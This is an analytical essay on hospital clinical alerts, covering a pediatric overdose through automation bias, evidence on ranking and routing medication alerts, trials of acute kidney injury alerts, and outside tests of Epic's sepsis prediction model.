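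A nurse working on an unfamiliar ward was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. She had only ever given this antibiotic as a liquid or through a vein. GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) reports that she thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. She wondered whether the boy was in a research program. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so the number may not have alarmed him. He swallowed them all, had a seizure and stopped breathing, but recovered.

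The nurse was right to have doubts, but she trusted the scan over them. This over-trust is a plain example of automation bias. A barcode scan can confirm only that a pill matches the order. The robot and the scan both relied on the same mistaken order, so their agreement with it added no evidence that the dose was safe. The dose alert was the one automatic check that could have caught the error, because it compared the order with the drug's usual limits, but the staff dismissed it and relied on the robot and the scan.

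A single case can't show how often this happens, and Wachter doesn't see it as a reason to return to paper. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he says patients are far safer with computers than without them. According to Skeptical Scalpel, the hospital's investigation found several causes, including an overly complex ordering program, a busy pharmacy with easily distracted staff, alert fatigue, and a culture that may have discouraged people from questioning their superiors or the computer.

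### What the hospital could change

Seegert reports that UCSF later changed its record system and internal procedures, but gives no details. Wachter recommends that staff be able to halt a process they doubt without being punished, which might have helped the nurse. He also wants hospitals to review their alerts one by one and remove any that people always dismiss.

The second recommendation needs care, because clinicians also dismiss many alerts that they should heed, as they did with the kidney warnings in Boston. Most overrides of maximum-dose alerts in intensive care are justified, so a hospital that removed the alerts clinicians override most often might well start with maximum-dose alerts, the type that was correct in San Francisco.

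Changing the order screen can prevent an error that an alert could only catch afterwards. After a similar overdose at another hospital, this one involving the seizure drug phenytoin, staff changed the order screen's default from three doses a day to one, according to a case report on PSNet. Such a change requires no extra work from doctors. But a default helps only when it suits most patients, and accounts of the San Francisco case suggest that a default meant to make children's doses safer contributed to the overdose there.

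Designers can also make an extreme dose harder to enter by accident. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for children's prescriptions that requires a doctor to retype any dose outside the permitted range. The designers preferred this to asking for a reason, because a doctor may have a good reason to exceed the limit and still mistype the number. Retyping the number she entered would not have helped the doctor in San Francisco, because she meant to type 160. She would have had a much better chance of noticing the mistake if she had needed to type the total dose, which was more than 6,000 mg.

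Data-entry errors still occur. A more recent UCSF proposal for reducing medication errors found problems on the prescriber's side in 15 of 36 errors during part of the 2024 fiscal year. Its review of prescribers' errors from that year and the year before found typing mistakes and badly chosen doses among the causes.

### Matching an alert's force to the danger

Both cases seem to support the same compromise, in which software interrupts forcefully for grave dangers and warns quietly, or not at all, about minor ones. PSNet recommends ranking alerts by severity and interrupting only for the severe ones.

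The best-known evidence for ranking alerts by severity comes from a 2009 study by Paterno and colleagues, which used 2004 alert data to compare two hospitals with the same drug-interaction checking service. Only the first hospital's software distinguished alerts by severity. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at that hospital and 34% at the other.

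The comparison has two weaknesses. The hospitals had different staff and patients, and probably different prescribing habits, any of which could affect how often clinicians accept an alert. A rate of exactly 100% is also suspicious, because a hard stop would produce it. If there was a hard stop, the figure would be little evidence of whether ranking helps people recognize a serious warning, and it would be unclear, as in Philadelphia, how many patients went without a drug they needed.

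In two intensive care units for children, a hospital introduced a system that combined hard stops with alerts that doctors could dismiss. Before the change, doctors reduced the dose after one in ten alerts. Afterwards, they did so for 24.7% of the dismissible alerts, according to *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts*, even though the alert rate had risen from 0.3% to 3.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the volume of alerts alone determines how people respond. But the hospital had replaced the whole dose-checking system, so the improvement may have come from better dose limits and not from combining hard stops with dismissible alerts.

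A hospital can also switch off its lower-severity alerts. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of "intermediate" severity and kept the "severe" ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The researchers looked separately at orders that had set off only one alert, so that they knew which alert the clinician was responding to.

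| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug–drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but clinicians may not have paid more attention to them. The "before" figure includes both intermediate and severe alerts, while the "after" figure includes only severe ones. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, switching off the intermediate alerts would have produced roughly the same increase without any change in behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that comparing severe alerts alone might have shown no difference.

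The other rows are more informative because the hospital didn't change those alerts. If fewer interruptions had restored clinicians' attention, they should have accepted more of the remaining warnings. But acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed the same, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. Five months may be too short for people to unlearn a habit, and nobody checked which responses were appropriate. Still, the results give little support to the idea that removing some alerts will make clinicians heed the others. The change more clearly saved time, since the share of drug orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%.

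Ranking also depends on judging the dangers well, and *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many levels there should be or what to call them. The US veterans' health system uses two, "critical" and "significant", while one proposal has five. One expert on the study's panel thought that a pair of drugs should count as more severe when doctors have an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk.

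That suggestion adds something that a plain severity ranking leaves out. Severity describes how bad the harm would be if it occurred, but not how likely it is in this patient or what the patient loses if the doctor gives up the drug. In the threshold rule, these are three separate quantities. Greater severity lowers the threshold for responding, but it doesn't make an alert more likely to be correct.

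The "very severe" interaction alerts at the teaching hospital warned of a real danger, but they often flagged patients whose doctors were only switching them between blood thinners. A hard stop on every such alert would have delayed routine changes of treatment.

So a hard stop is easiest to justify when the alert is nearly always right and the patient can safely wait or take something else. The order for 38½ pills fits well. No ordinary treatment requires that many, and a delay while someone phoned the pharmacy would have done the boy little harm. The Philadelphia alert fits less well because some patients needed both drugs promptly.

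### Sending alerts to pharmacists

The other way to spare doctors is to send an alert to someone else, who can look into it and call the doctor only if necessary. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies to see which designs led prescribers to accept more advice. Pop-ups that interrupted the prescriber did worst. None of the common variations on them (ranking by severity, adding a button for the usual correction, or requiring a reason for an override) appeared to raise acceptance. Tailoring alerts to people's roles, mostly by sending some alerts to pharmacists, was the only change that did.

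The review excluded hard stops because it examined what prescribers do when they are free to choose. The exclusion may explain why ranking looks so much weaker in the review than in the study by Paterno and colleagues.

The evidence for pharmacists is thinner than the total of 39 studies implies. About half of the studies counted clicks in the pop-up, and the others checked patients' charts for later changes. In three studies that used both methods, acceptance rates were about twice as high on average when measured from charts. In one of them, the rate was 18% by clicks and 47% by charts, because doctors often dismissed a warning and adjusted the prescription later. In Seoul, by contrast, checking the charts had lowered the rate. Because the two methods give such different results, Hussain and colleagues compared only the 22 studies that used charts. Fifteen of these tested pop-ups for prescribers,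 and four of the other seven sent alerts to pharmacists.

Those four also dealt with particular subjects, such as the choice of antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors may accept more advice on these subjects no matter who delivers it. The comparison is also uneven if pharmacists discard false alerts before contacting doctors, because the doctors then see a better selection of warnings. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists made about 32 recommendations for every 1,000 overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted about 25 of those recommendations.

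The filtering still saves doctors time, since hearing from a pharmacist 32 times and agreeing 25 times takes much less time than dismissing 1,000 pop-ups. But most of the work has moved to the pharmacist, and the hospital needs enough staff to do it. At UCSF, pharmacists were already receiving more than five times as many pop-ups as doctors, and one of them dismissed the warning about the 38½ pills. A hospital that sends its alerts to pharmacists without giving them time to investigate may only be shifting alert fatigue from doctors to pharmacists.

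Hussain and colleagues suggest that etiquette also matters, since people may take advice better from a considerate colleague than from a pop-up. In one highly computerized hospital, doctors were more likely to act on pharmacists' electronic messages if they already worked with the pharmacist, according to a summary on PSNet. In the control group of the Philadelphia trial, however, pharmacists phoned about a dangerous interaction, and few clinicians changed course within ten minutes.

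*Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes a planned randomized trial that will vary the design of alerts while keeping their subject the same. The alerts concern newer blood-thinning pills. Up to 10–15% of patients taking these pills receive an unsafe dose. Prescribers will be randomly assigned to different alerts, including some that connect them with pharmacists who specialize in these drugs. The plan also includes monitoring patients after the first prescription, because changes in their kidney function or other medicines may make a safe dose unsafe.

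## Kidney-injury alerts: accurate warnings that did not help patients

Many medication alerts are wrong for the patient, so when they fail to improve care, it is hard to tell whether the advice or the clinician's response was at fault. Alerts for acute kidney injury, an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood, largely avoid this problem. The condition affects about 15% of hospital patients and is associated with a nearly tenfold increase in deaths in hospital, as Wilson, Martin and colleagues report in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021). It causes no obvious symptoms, and fewer than half of cases appear in the patient's record, so an alert seems a sensible way to improve care.

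The software needs only blood results. Kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine, which builds up in the blood when they filter less. Under the international criteria, a patient has acute kidney injury if creatinine rises by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reaches 1.5 times its lowest level of the past week. Low urine output also counts, but hospitals record it too unreliably for most alerts to use. An alert that applies the creatinine rule is correct by definition, so if patients do no better with it, the reason must be what happens after the alert.

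The definition is imperfect because creatinine varies somewhat from test to test and a patient's normal level is often unknown. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (Nguyen and Menon, 2021) cites a false-positive rate of up to 30% for alerts based on creatinine alone. But doctors diagnose the condition by the same criteria, so the alert is about as accurate as the diagnosis.

### The Yale trial

Between March 2018 and December 2019, the records software at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system randomly assigned 6,030 patients with kidney injury to usual care or to a pop-up alert. The alert appeared whenever someone who could place orders for the patient opened the chart. Anyone who agreed or disagreed with it did not see it again for 48 hours. It had a button for adding kidney injury to the patient's problem list and a link to a set of tests, but it did not recommend a treatment.

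The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis (in which a machine filters the blood) or death within 14 days. At least one of these occurred in 653 of 3,059 patients with alerts (21.3%) and 622 of 2,971 without (20.9%). The relative risk (the risk with alerts divided by the risk without) was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13. Wilson and colleagues had decided beforehand that a 20% reduction would justify interrupting clinicians. Even a 10% reduction is unlikely given this interval.

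Clinicians responded only slightly to the alerts. They ordered more intravenous fluids and more tests, and recorded the diagnosis more often, but they requested a kidney specialist for about 24% of patients in each group.

### More deaths in two hospitals

The overall result masked a worrying difference in deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients. Within 14 days, 59 people in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 in the usual-care group (8.6%). At the usual-care rate, about 27 fewer people in the alert group would have died.

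When the researchers analysed the steps between alert and death, fluids did not appear to account for the difference in deaths, even though too much fluid can be dangerous when the kidneys cannot remove it. Neither did breathing rates or oxygen levels, which too much fluid would tend to worsen. The researchers also found no explanation in patients' drugs, which clinicians received the alert, or how many other alerts they were getting. With only 92 deaths to analyse, these checks could easily have missed a cause.

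Patients in the alert group may also have been sicker from the start. Adjusting for age, illness and other characteristics lowered the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58, so these differences may explain some of the gap but probably not all.

This gap is more likely to be due to chance than Wilson and colleagues suggest. They consider chance unlikely because a gap this large would arise only about three times in a thousand if alerts had no effect. Before alerts began at the two hospitals where the problem appeared, the researchers had planned to compare all six hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Searching for what the worst-performing hospitals have in common will produce striking differences more often than three times in a thousand. The test for any variation among the six hospitals gave only borderline evidence (P = 0.05).

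Across all six hospitals, the death rate was 8.9% both with and without alerts. In the four teaching hospitals it was 7.9% with alerts and 9.0% without, and this difference offset the extra deaths in the other two. This pattern could have arisen by chance even if alerts had no effect on deaths. Wilson and colleagues suggest that teaching hospitals may have better safeguards against mistaken treatment, but that would explain only why alerts did no harm there, not why fewer patients died.

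However, there is some evidence that the usual-care group was not just unusually lucky, because the two non-teaching hospitals had also had a death rate of 8.6% among such patients before the trial. The researchers had enrolled patients without their consent on the assumption that the trial posed minimal risk. As in Philadelphia, people were confident about an alert's effects before anyone had measured them. The researchers call the result "hypothesis generating", which seems right, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which is inconsistent with that description and goes further than the data allow.

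### More treatment without better results

An earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania had also found no benefit. Researchers sent a page or email about kidney injury to the clinicians of 1,201 patients and gave 1,192 other patients usual care. Nguyen and Menon report no difference between the groups in a combined measure of creatinine rise, dialysis and death over seven days. The alerts did not lead clinicians to retest creatinine or call specialists more often, or to prescribe fewer drugs that can harm the kidneys.

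Since care had hardly changed, the trial could not show whether better care would have helped. F. Perry Wilson, who led both this trial and the Yale one, said the team had given clinicians a tool and "didn't teach them how to use it", according to Medical Xpress' *Electronic alerts may do more harm than good for kidney patients* (2015). Specialist consultations and dialysis increased in one subset of patients, but with no sign that care improved.

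A later analysis of the Pennsylvania data suggested that alerts might help older patients, women and people with lower starting creatinine. The Yale trial did not support this, because its alerts had similar effects across age, sex and starting creatinine.

A trial at a teaching hospital in Nanjing, China, is a better test of whether responding helps, because clinicians there responded strongly (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*). The researchers sent messages to clinicians' phones, up to three times per patient. Each message gave the creatinine result, a contact number for a kidney specialist, and general advice, such as improving the patient's circulation and stopping unnecessary drugs that can harm the kidneys. The table compares clinicians' responses in Nanjing and at Yale.

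| | Yale, usual care | Yale, alert | Nanjing, usual care | Nanjing, alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluids ordered or started | 34.8% | 38.4% | 61.8% | 82.6% |
| Urine test | 14.9% | 17.0% | 13.0% | 36.2% |
| Creatinine measured again | 85.2% | 87.2% | 75.0% | 92.5% |
| Given anti-inflammatory painkillers | 5.6% | 4.7% | 11.0% | 5.0% |
| Kidney injury recorded | 63.0% | 70.0% | 27.3% | 49.9% |
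| Died | 8.9% | 8.9% | 34.0% | 35.6% |

The Yale figures mostly cover care over one day and deaths over 14 days, while the Nanjing figures mostly cover care over two or three days and deaths over 28 days. In Nanjing, the alerts produced large changes in almost everything the researchers hoped clinicians would do, yet kidney function was no better over the next week. More patients in the alert group had dialysis in hospital (18.8% against 15.9%), although chance could explain the difference.

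A significant weakness of the trial is that the researchers excluded more than half of the 4,536 patients after randomization, because the software could not screen out everyone who was ineligible. Such exclusions can make the randomized groups less comparable. Of the remaining patients, 61% were in intensive care, so the result may not apply to milder cases.

The extra care may have achieved so little because acute kidney injury has many causes. A dehydrated patient may need fluid, while a patient with a failing heart may need less of it, and both can have the same creatinine result. Clinicians cannot distinguish between these patients from an alert that goes out for everyone who meets the creatinine rule.

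### Making the advice more specific

Researchers tried to close this gap in two further trials. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) reported on 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking at least one of three types of drug that might make it worse: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. Clinicians who received alerts stopped at least one such drug within a day for 61.1% of patients, compared with 55.9% under usual care. The combined outcome from the first Yale trial occurred in 23.1% of patients in the alert group and 25.3% under usual care, a difference that could be due to chance.

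The results for each type of drug don't fit a simple story in which stopping the drug protects the kidneys:

- Guidelines strongly recommend stopping the painkillers. Clinicians did so for 79% of patients without an alert and 82% with one, which left the alert little to add.
- The alerts had their largest effect on the blood pressure drugs, raising the share of patients taken off them from 62% to 71%. These patients did no better as a result.
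- For the acid-reducing drugs, the share rose only from 17% to 22%, yet this was the one group in which patients seemed to benefit. The combined outcome fell from 31% to 27%.

Even among patients taking acid-reducing drugs, the researchers estimated that stopping the drug accounted for only about 11% of the apparent benefit. Other changes in care may explain the rest, or the whole finding may be due to chance, since the researchers examined several subgroups.

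The other trial replaced the automatic advice with advice from human experts. Wilson told Newswise that the group suspected clinicians did not know which tests and treatments to start. Aklilu, Menez and colleagues (2024), in *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, therefore had a physician and a pharmacist write recommendations for each patient within an hour of the alert. The trial, KAT-AKI, included 4,003 patients at seven hospitals. The combined outcome occurred in 19.8% of patients whose clinicians received the recommendations and 18.4% of the others (a difference of 1.4 percentage points, interval −1.1 to 3.8).

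The researchers randomized patients only after the team had written its recommendations, so they had recommendations for the usual-care group too. Clinicians carried out 2,459 of the 7,270 recommendations they received (33.8%). They also carried out 1,766 of the 7,269 they never saw (24.3%), because they had reached the same decision themselves. The team therefore caused only about 10 extra actions for every 100 recommendations, rather than the 34 that someone might infer from the acceptance rate alone. With an average of 3.6 recommendations per patient, that is roughly one extra action for every three patients.

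The advice in KAT-AKI may therefore have been ineffective, or clinicians may have followed too little of it for any benefit to show. According to a summary on Rethinking Clinical Trials, the team concluded that more personalized alerts might still improve outcomes. That is possible, but the advice in KAT-AKI was already tailored to each patient, and the trial found no sign of benefit.

*Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reports a Chicago trial of intervening before kidney injury occurred. The researchers used a learned model to find 180 patients at risk, then randomly assigned about half of them to a visit from a kidney specialist, who also spoke with the patient's doctors. Kidney injury developed in 42% of this group and 36% of the usual-care group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial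 was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Doctors in Chicago fully followed 41% of the visiting specialists' advice on drugs, fluids and blood pressure support. In the usual-care group, where doctors had asked for the specialist themselves, they followed 68%. The 68% figure is based on only 22 recommendations, but doctors may well be more willing to take advice they have requested. Jay Koyner, one of the researchers, told readers not to assume that all such advice works, and said that future studies must establish which drug changes help (Pharmacy Times, 2026).

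### Why some studies found fewer deaths

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies, six of them randomized trials, covering 41,837 patients. The relative risk of death with alerts was 0.96, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.03, so the data fit anything from a modest benefit to a very small harm. With alerts, clinicians called kidney specialists more often, recorded more cases of acute kidney injury and prescribed fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers.

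With alerts, kidney injury was less likely to worsen (relative risk 0.91), but patients were more likely to have dialysis (1.16). The first finding came from five studies, and results differed significantly between the randomized and non-randomized ones. The second is hard to interpret because dialysis is both a sign of failing kidneys and a treatment that doctors choose. More consultations may simply lead to earlier dialysis. Chen and colleagues rated the certainty of the dialysis evidence as very low.

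Most of the encouraging evidence comes from comparing patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts. In one study, *Does acute kidney injury alerting improve patient outcomes?*, fewer patients died in hospital with alerts in place, but longer-term mortality did not change significantly. Nguyen and Menon report that deaths among patients with kidney injury in Pittsburgh fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after alerts began. Deaths among other patients did not fall, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation, but something else about the treatment of kidney injury may have changed at the same time.

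Better detection can also make a death rate fall without saving anyone. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with known kidney injury die. An alert then leads doctors to test more people and find 25 more patients with milder injury, one of whom dies. The death rate drops from 10% to 8.8% (11 of 125), even though no patient's outcome has changed. Nguyen and Menon describe a study of national alerts in Wales that reported both more cases and lower mortality, which is what this effect would produce.

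A randomized trial in five UK hospitals avoided some of these problems by introducing alerts at different times in different hospitals. Hospital stays became shorter, but deaths within 30 days did not change. Each hospital also received a checklist of recommended care and an education programme alongside the alerts, so the trial could not show how much the alerts contributed to the shorter stays.

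### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

*Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury* (Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the Welsh alerts using regression discontinuity, a method that compares patients just above and just below a cutoff. Most of these alerts appear when creatinine has risen by 50%. A patient with a 49% rise is medically almost the same as one with a 51% rise, and random variation in the test can put a patient on either side. Close to the cutoff, the rule therefore assigns alerts almost at random.

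The researchers plotted patients' outcomes against their creatinine rise and fitted separate lines below and above the 50% cutoff. The lines can slope because death rates may climb steadily as creatinine rises. But if the alert has an effect, there should also be a gap between the lines at the cutoff, and the size of that gap measures the effect.

One correction is necessary because the cutoff did not fully determine who received an alert. Some patients below it qualified under the rule for rapid rises, for example. The researchers therefore calculated:

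effect of an alert = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share of patients with an alert

If the share of patients with an alert jumped from 20% to 70% at the cutoff, say, and the death rate rose by one percentage point, the estimated effect of an alert would be 1 ÷ 0.5, or two percentage points. This estimate applies only to patients near the cutoff whose alert depended on which side of it they fell. It doesn't show whether alerts help patients whose creatinine has doubled.

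The method fails if patients on the two sides of the cutoff differ in some way other than the alert. Xie and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in age, earlier kidney function or poverty. They also found no jump in outcomes an alert should not affect, such as new cancer diagnoses, or in the main outcomes during a period before the alerts existed.

The data, from 2016 to 2021, covered 861,494 hospital admissions and 354,505 blood tests taken in the community after a hospital stay. The table gives the main estimates.

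| Outcome | Rate just below the cutoff | Effect of an alert, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a year, hospital patients | 29.8% | +1.3 (−3.1 to +4.7) |
| Death within a year, community patients | 25.3% | +2.1 (−3.4 to +6.7) |
| Emergency visit or readmission within 180 days, hospital patients | 53.0% | +0.1 (−3.8 to +4.2) |
| Kidney injury coded in the hospital record | 16.1% | +5.9 (+2.2 to +7.6) |

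Xie and colleagues conclude that the alerts had no effect on survival, but the intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. The data would still fit three fewer deaths per 100 hospital patients, or about a tenth of all deaths in this group. The study does make a large benefit unlikely. It covered ordinary practice across a whole country, where the lower death rates found in the before-and-after studies should also have appeared if alerts had caused a big improvement.

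One of the eight Welsh health boards used a more forceful alert. In the other seven, the alert was a line of text under the creatinine result, with a link to guidelines. In this one, laboratory staff also phoned the patient's clinical team, who were supposed to complete a checklist of care. Alerts there raised the coding of kidney injury by 12.7 points and repeat creatinine tests by 9.8 points, but kidney function, readmissions and deaths showed no clear improvement. The researchers report no evidence of the harm suspected in non-teaching hospitals at Yale, though the subgroups they list do not separate hospitals by teaching status.

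### Why acceptance is the wrong target

A clinician who follows a correct kidney alert falls into the "appropriate reliance" cell of the grid in the first section. The Nanjing clinicians who received alerts took the recommended actions far more often than their colleagues without alerts, but their patients did not measurably benefit. The grid does not show whether following the advice helped patients.

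The threshold rule accounts for benefit in its formula, cost ÷ (cost + benefit). A kidney alert is almost certain to be right, so even a fairly small benefit would justify a response. But if the benefit is zero, the threshold is 1, and no alert's probability of being right can exceed that. Making such an alert more accurate, or persuading more clinicians to accept it, would only add to their work.

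The benefit may be small because the alert arrives late, since creatinine rises only after kidney function has fallen. Clinicians may also already know about the injury. At Yale, they measured creatinine again for 85% of patients without an alert. Even a clinician who learns something new from the alert may have no proven treatment to give.

Following good advice can still help patients considerably. Churpek and colleagues point to BigpAK-2, a 2025 trial of 1,180 surgical patients whose urine tests had shown a high risk of kidney injury. Clinicians gave all the recommended preventive care to 47% of patients in one group and 5% in the other. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 14.4% of the first group and 22.3% of the second. In a programme for children called NINJA, software identifies patients taking drugs that can harm the kidneys, and pharmacists recommend daily creatinine tests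 for them. Nguyen and Menon report a 23.8% fall in kidney injury across nine hospitals, though without a randomized comparison. Both programmes began before the injury and tied the warning to particular actions.

A hospital that judged alerts by how often clinicians accepted them would have called Nanjing's a success and preferred the phoned alerts in Wales to the silent ones. To find out whether an alert is worth accepting, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without it. The Yale software withheld the pop-up at random to make this comparison, and the Welsh researchers used existing records. The answer will vary by condition. Some evidence suggests that sepsis alerts lower mortality, but a kidney alert with the same acceptance rate may not help patients.

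## The Epic sepsis model and its outside tests

A kidney alert is nearly always right because the blood test that triggers it also defines the condition. Sepsis, a damaging response to infection, has no such test, and early signs such as fever and a fast pulse have many other causes. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that mortality rises by 4% with each hour before treatment.

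An accurate early warning would therefore be valuable. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before any outside group had published a large test of it. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic's records software covered 48% of US acute-care hospital beds in 2022, and that Epic gives hospitals incentives to use its algorithms.

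### Version 1 at Michigan

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and checked the first version of the model on about 405,000 patient encounters. The model weights items in a patient's record, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, blood results, procedures and drugs, and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

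In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic sepsis model, which is a test on patients from places or periods other than those its developers used. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, using a score threshold of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
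| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model flagged 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those had sepsis. It missed 67% of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Patients it did not flag were only slightly less likely to have sepsis than patients overall (5.4% compared with 6.6%).

The researchers also calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

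A sepsis alert is most useful for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. It missed another 1,709, of whom 60% had received antibiotics in time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. That leaves about 680 who had not. In total, doctors were slow to treat roughly 870 patients, and the model flagged 21% of them. Flagging 18% of all patients at random would have caught about 18% of this group. The model did much better with the patients whom doctors treated promptly, flagging about 39%.

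Epic disputed the study. Jercich quotes the company as saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that nurses and attending physicians should use a higher one. Epic also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

The first point is partly right, because a higher threshold would have meant fewer false alerts. But 6 was within Epic's suggested range, and the model already missed 67% of cases at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. The threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Clinicians would have had to answer 6,971 alerts to reach the 183 patients, or 38 for each patient.

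Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which staff assign for payment. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone is imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis but is a poor guide to when it began, which matters because a warning is only useful if it comes early enough.

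### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model's score rises at 2:15, partly because of the antibiotic order, and triggers an alert. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. A test that compares the alert with the formal criteria will count this as 45 minutes of warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert. This problem is called label leakage. It occurs when a model's input data already contain signs of the outcome it is meant to predict.

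Kamran and colleagues measured how much this affected version 1. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. Lactate is an acid that can build up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. They then scored the model three times, removing more of the later data each time.

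| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors ordered any of the tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Only the last row covers the period when doctors could have learned something new from an alert. An alert at that stage had a 5% chance of being right, about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the model's accuracy at this point to a coin toss.

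Leakage probably accounts for only part of the fall, because any model would struggle early in a stay, when there is less information. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. It used none of the doctors' orders, so it could not copy the doctors. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, which is close to guessing, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15.

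Differences in how long patients were scored could alone push the AUROC below 0.5, so the value of 0.47 doesn't mean the model was reliably wrong. The researchers used each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis often had only a few hours of scores before a doctor became suspicious, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days, which gave their scores more chances to reach a high value.

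Results elsewhere were mixed. Version 1 performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) report in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that it also performed poorly in two county emergency departments in Houston.

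Some evidence also favours the model. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes a randomized study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, in which physicians and pharmacists worked together on the alerts and care improved. Epic supplied that account, and the study tested the alerts and the teamwork together. Dutta and colleagues describe another study, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. But it compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes. As with kidney injury, recording more mild cases could have lowered the death rate by itself.

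### More alerts from fewer patients

A model's alerts can change even when its software stays the same. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts from version 1 of the model in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

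The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains some but not all of the increase in the share. If only patients without alerts had left, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, or 14% of the smaller patient total. So the patients in hospital during the outbreak must have set off more alerts than those they replaced.

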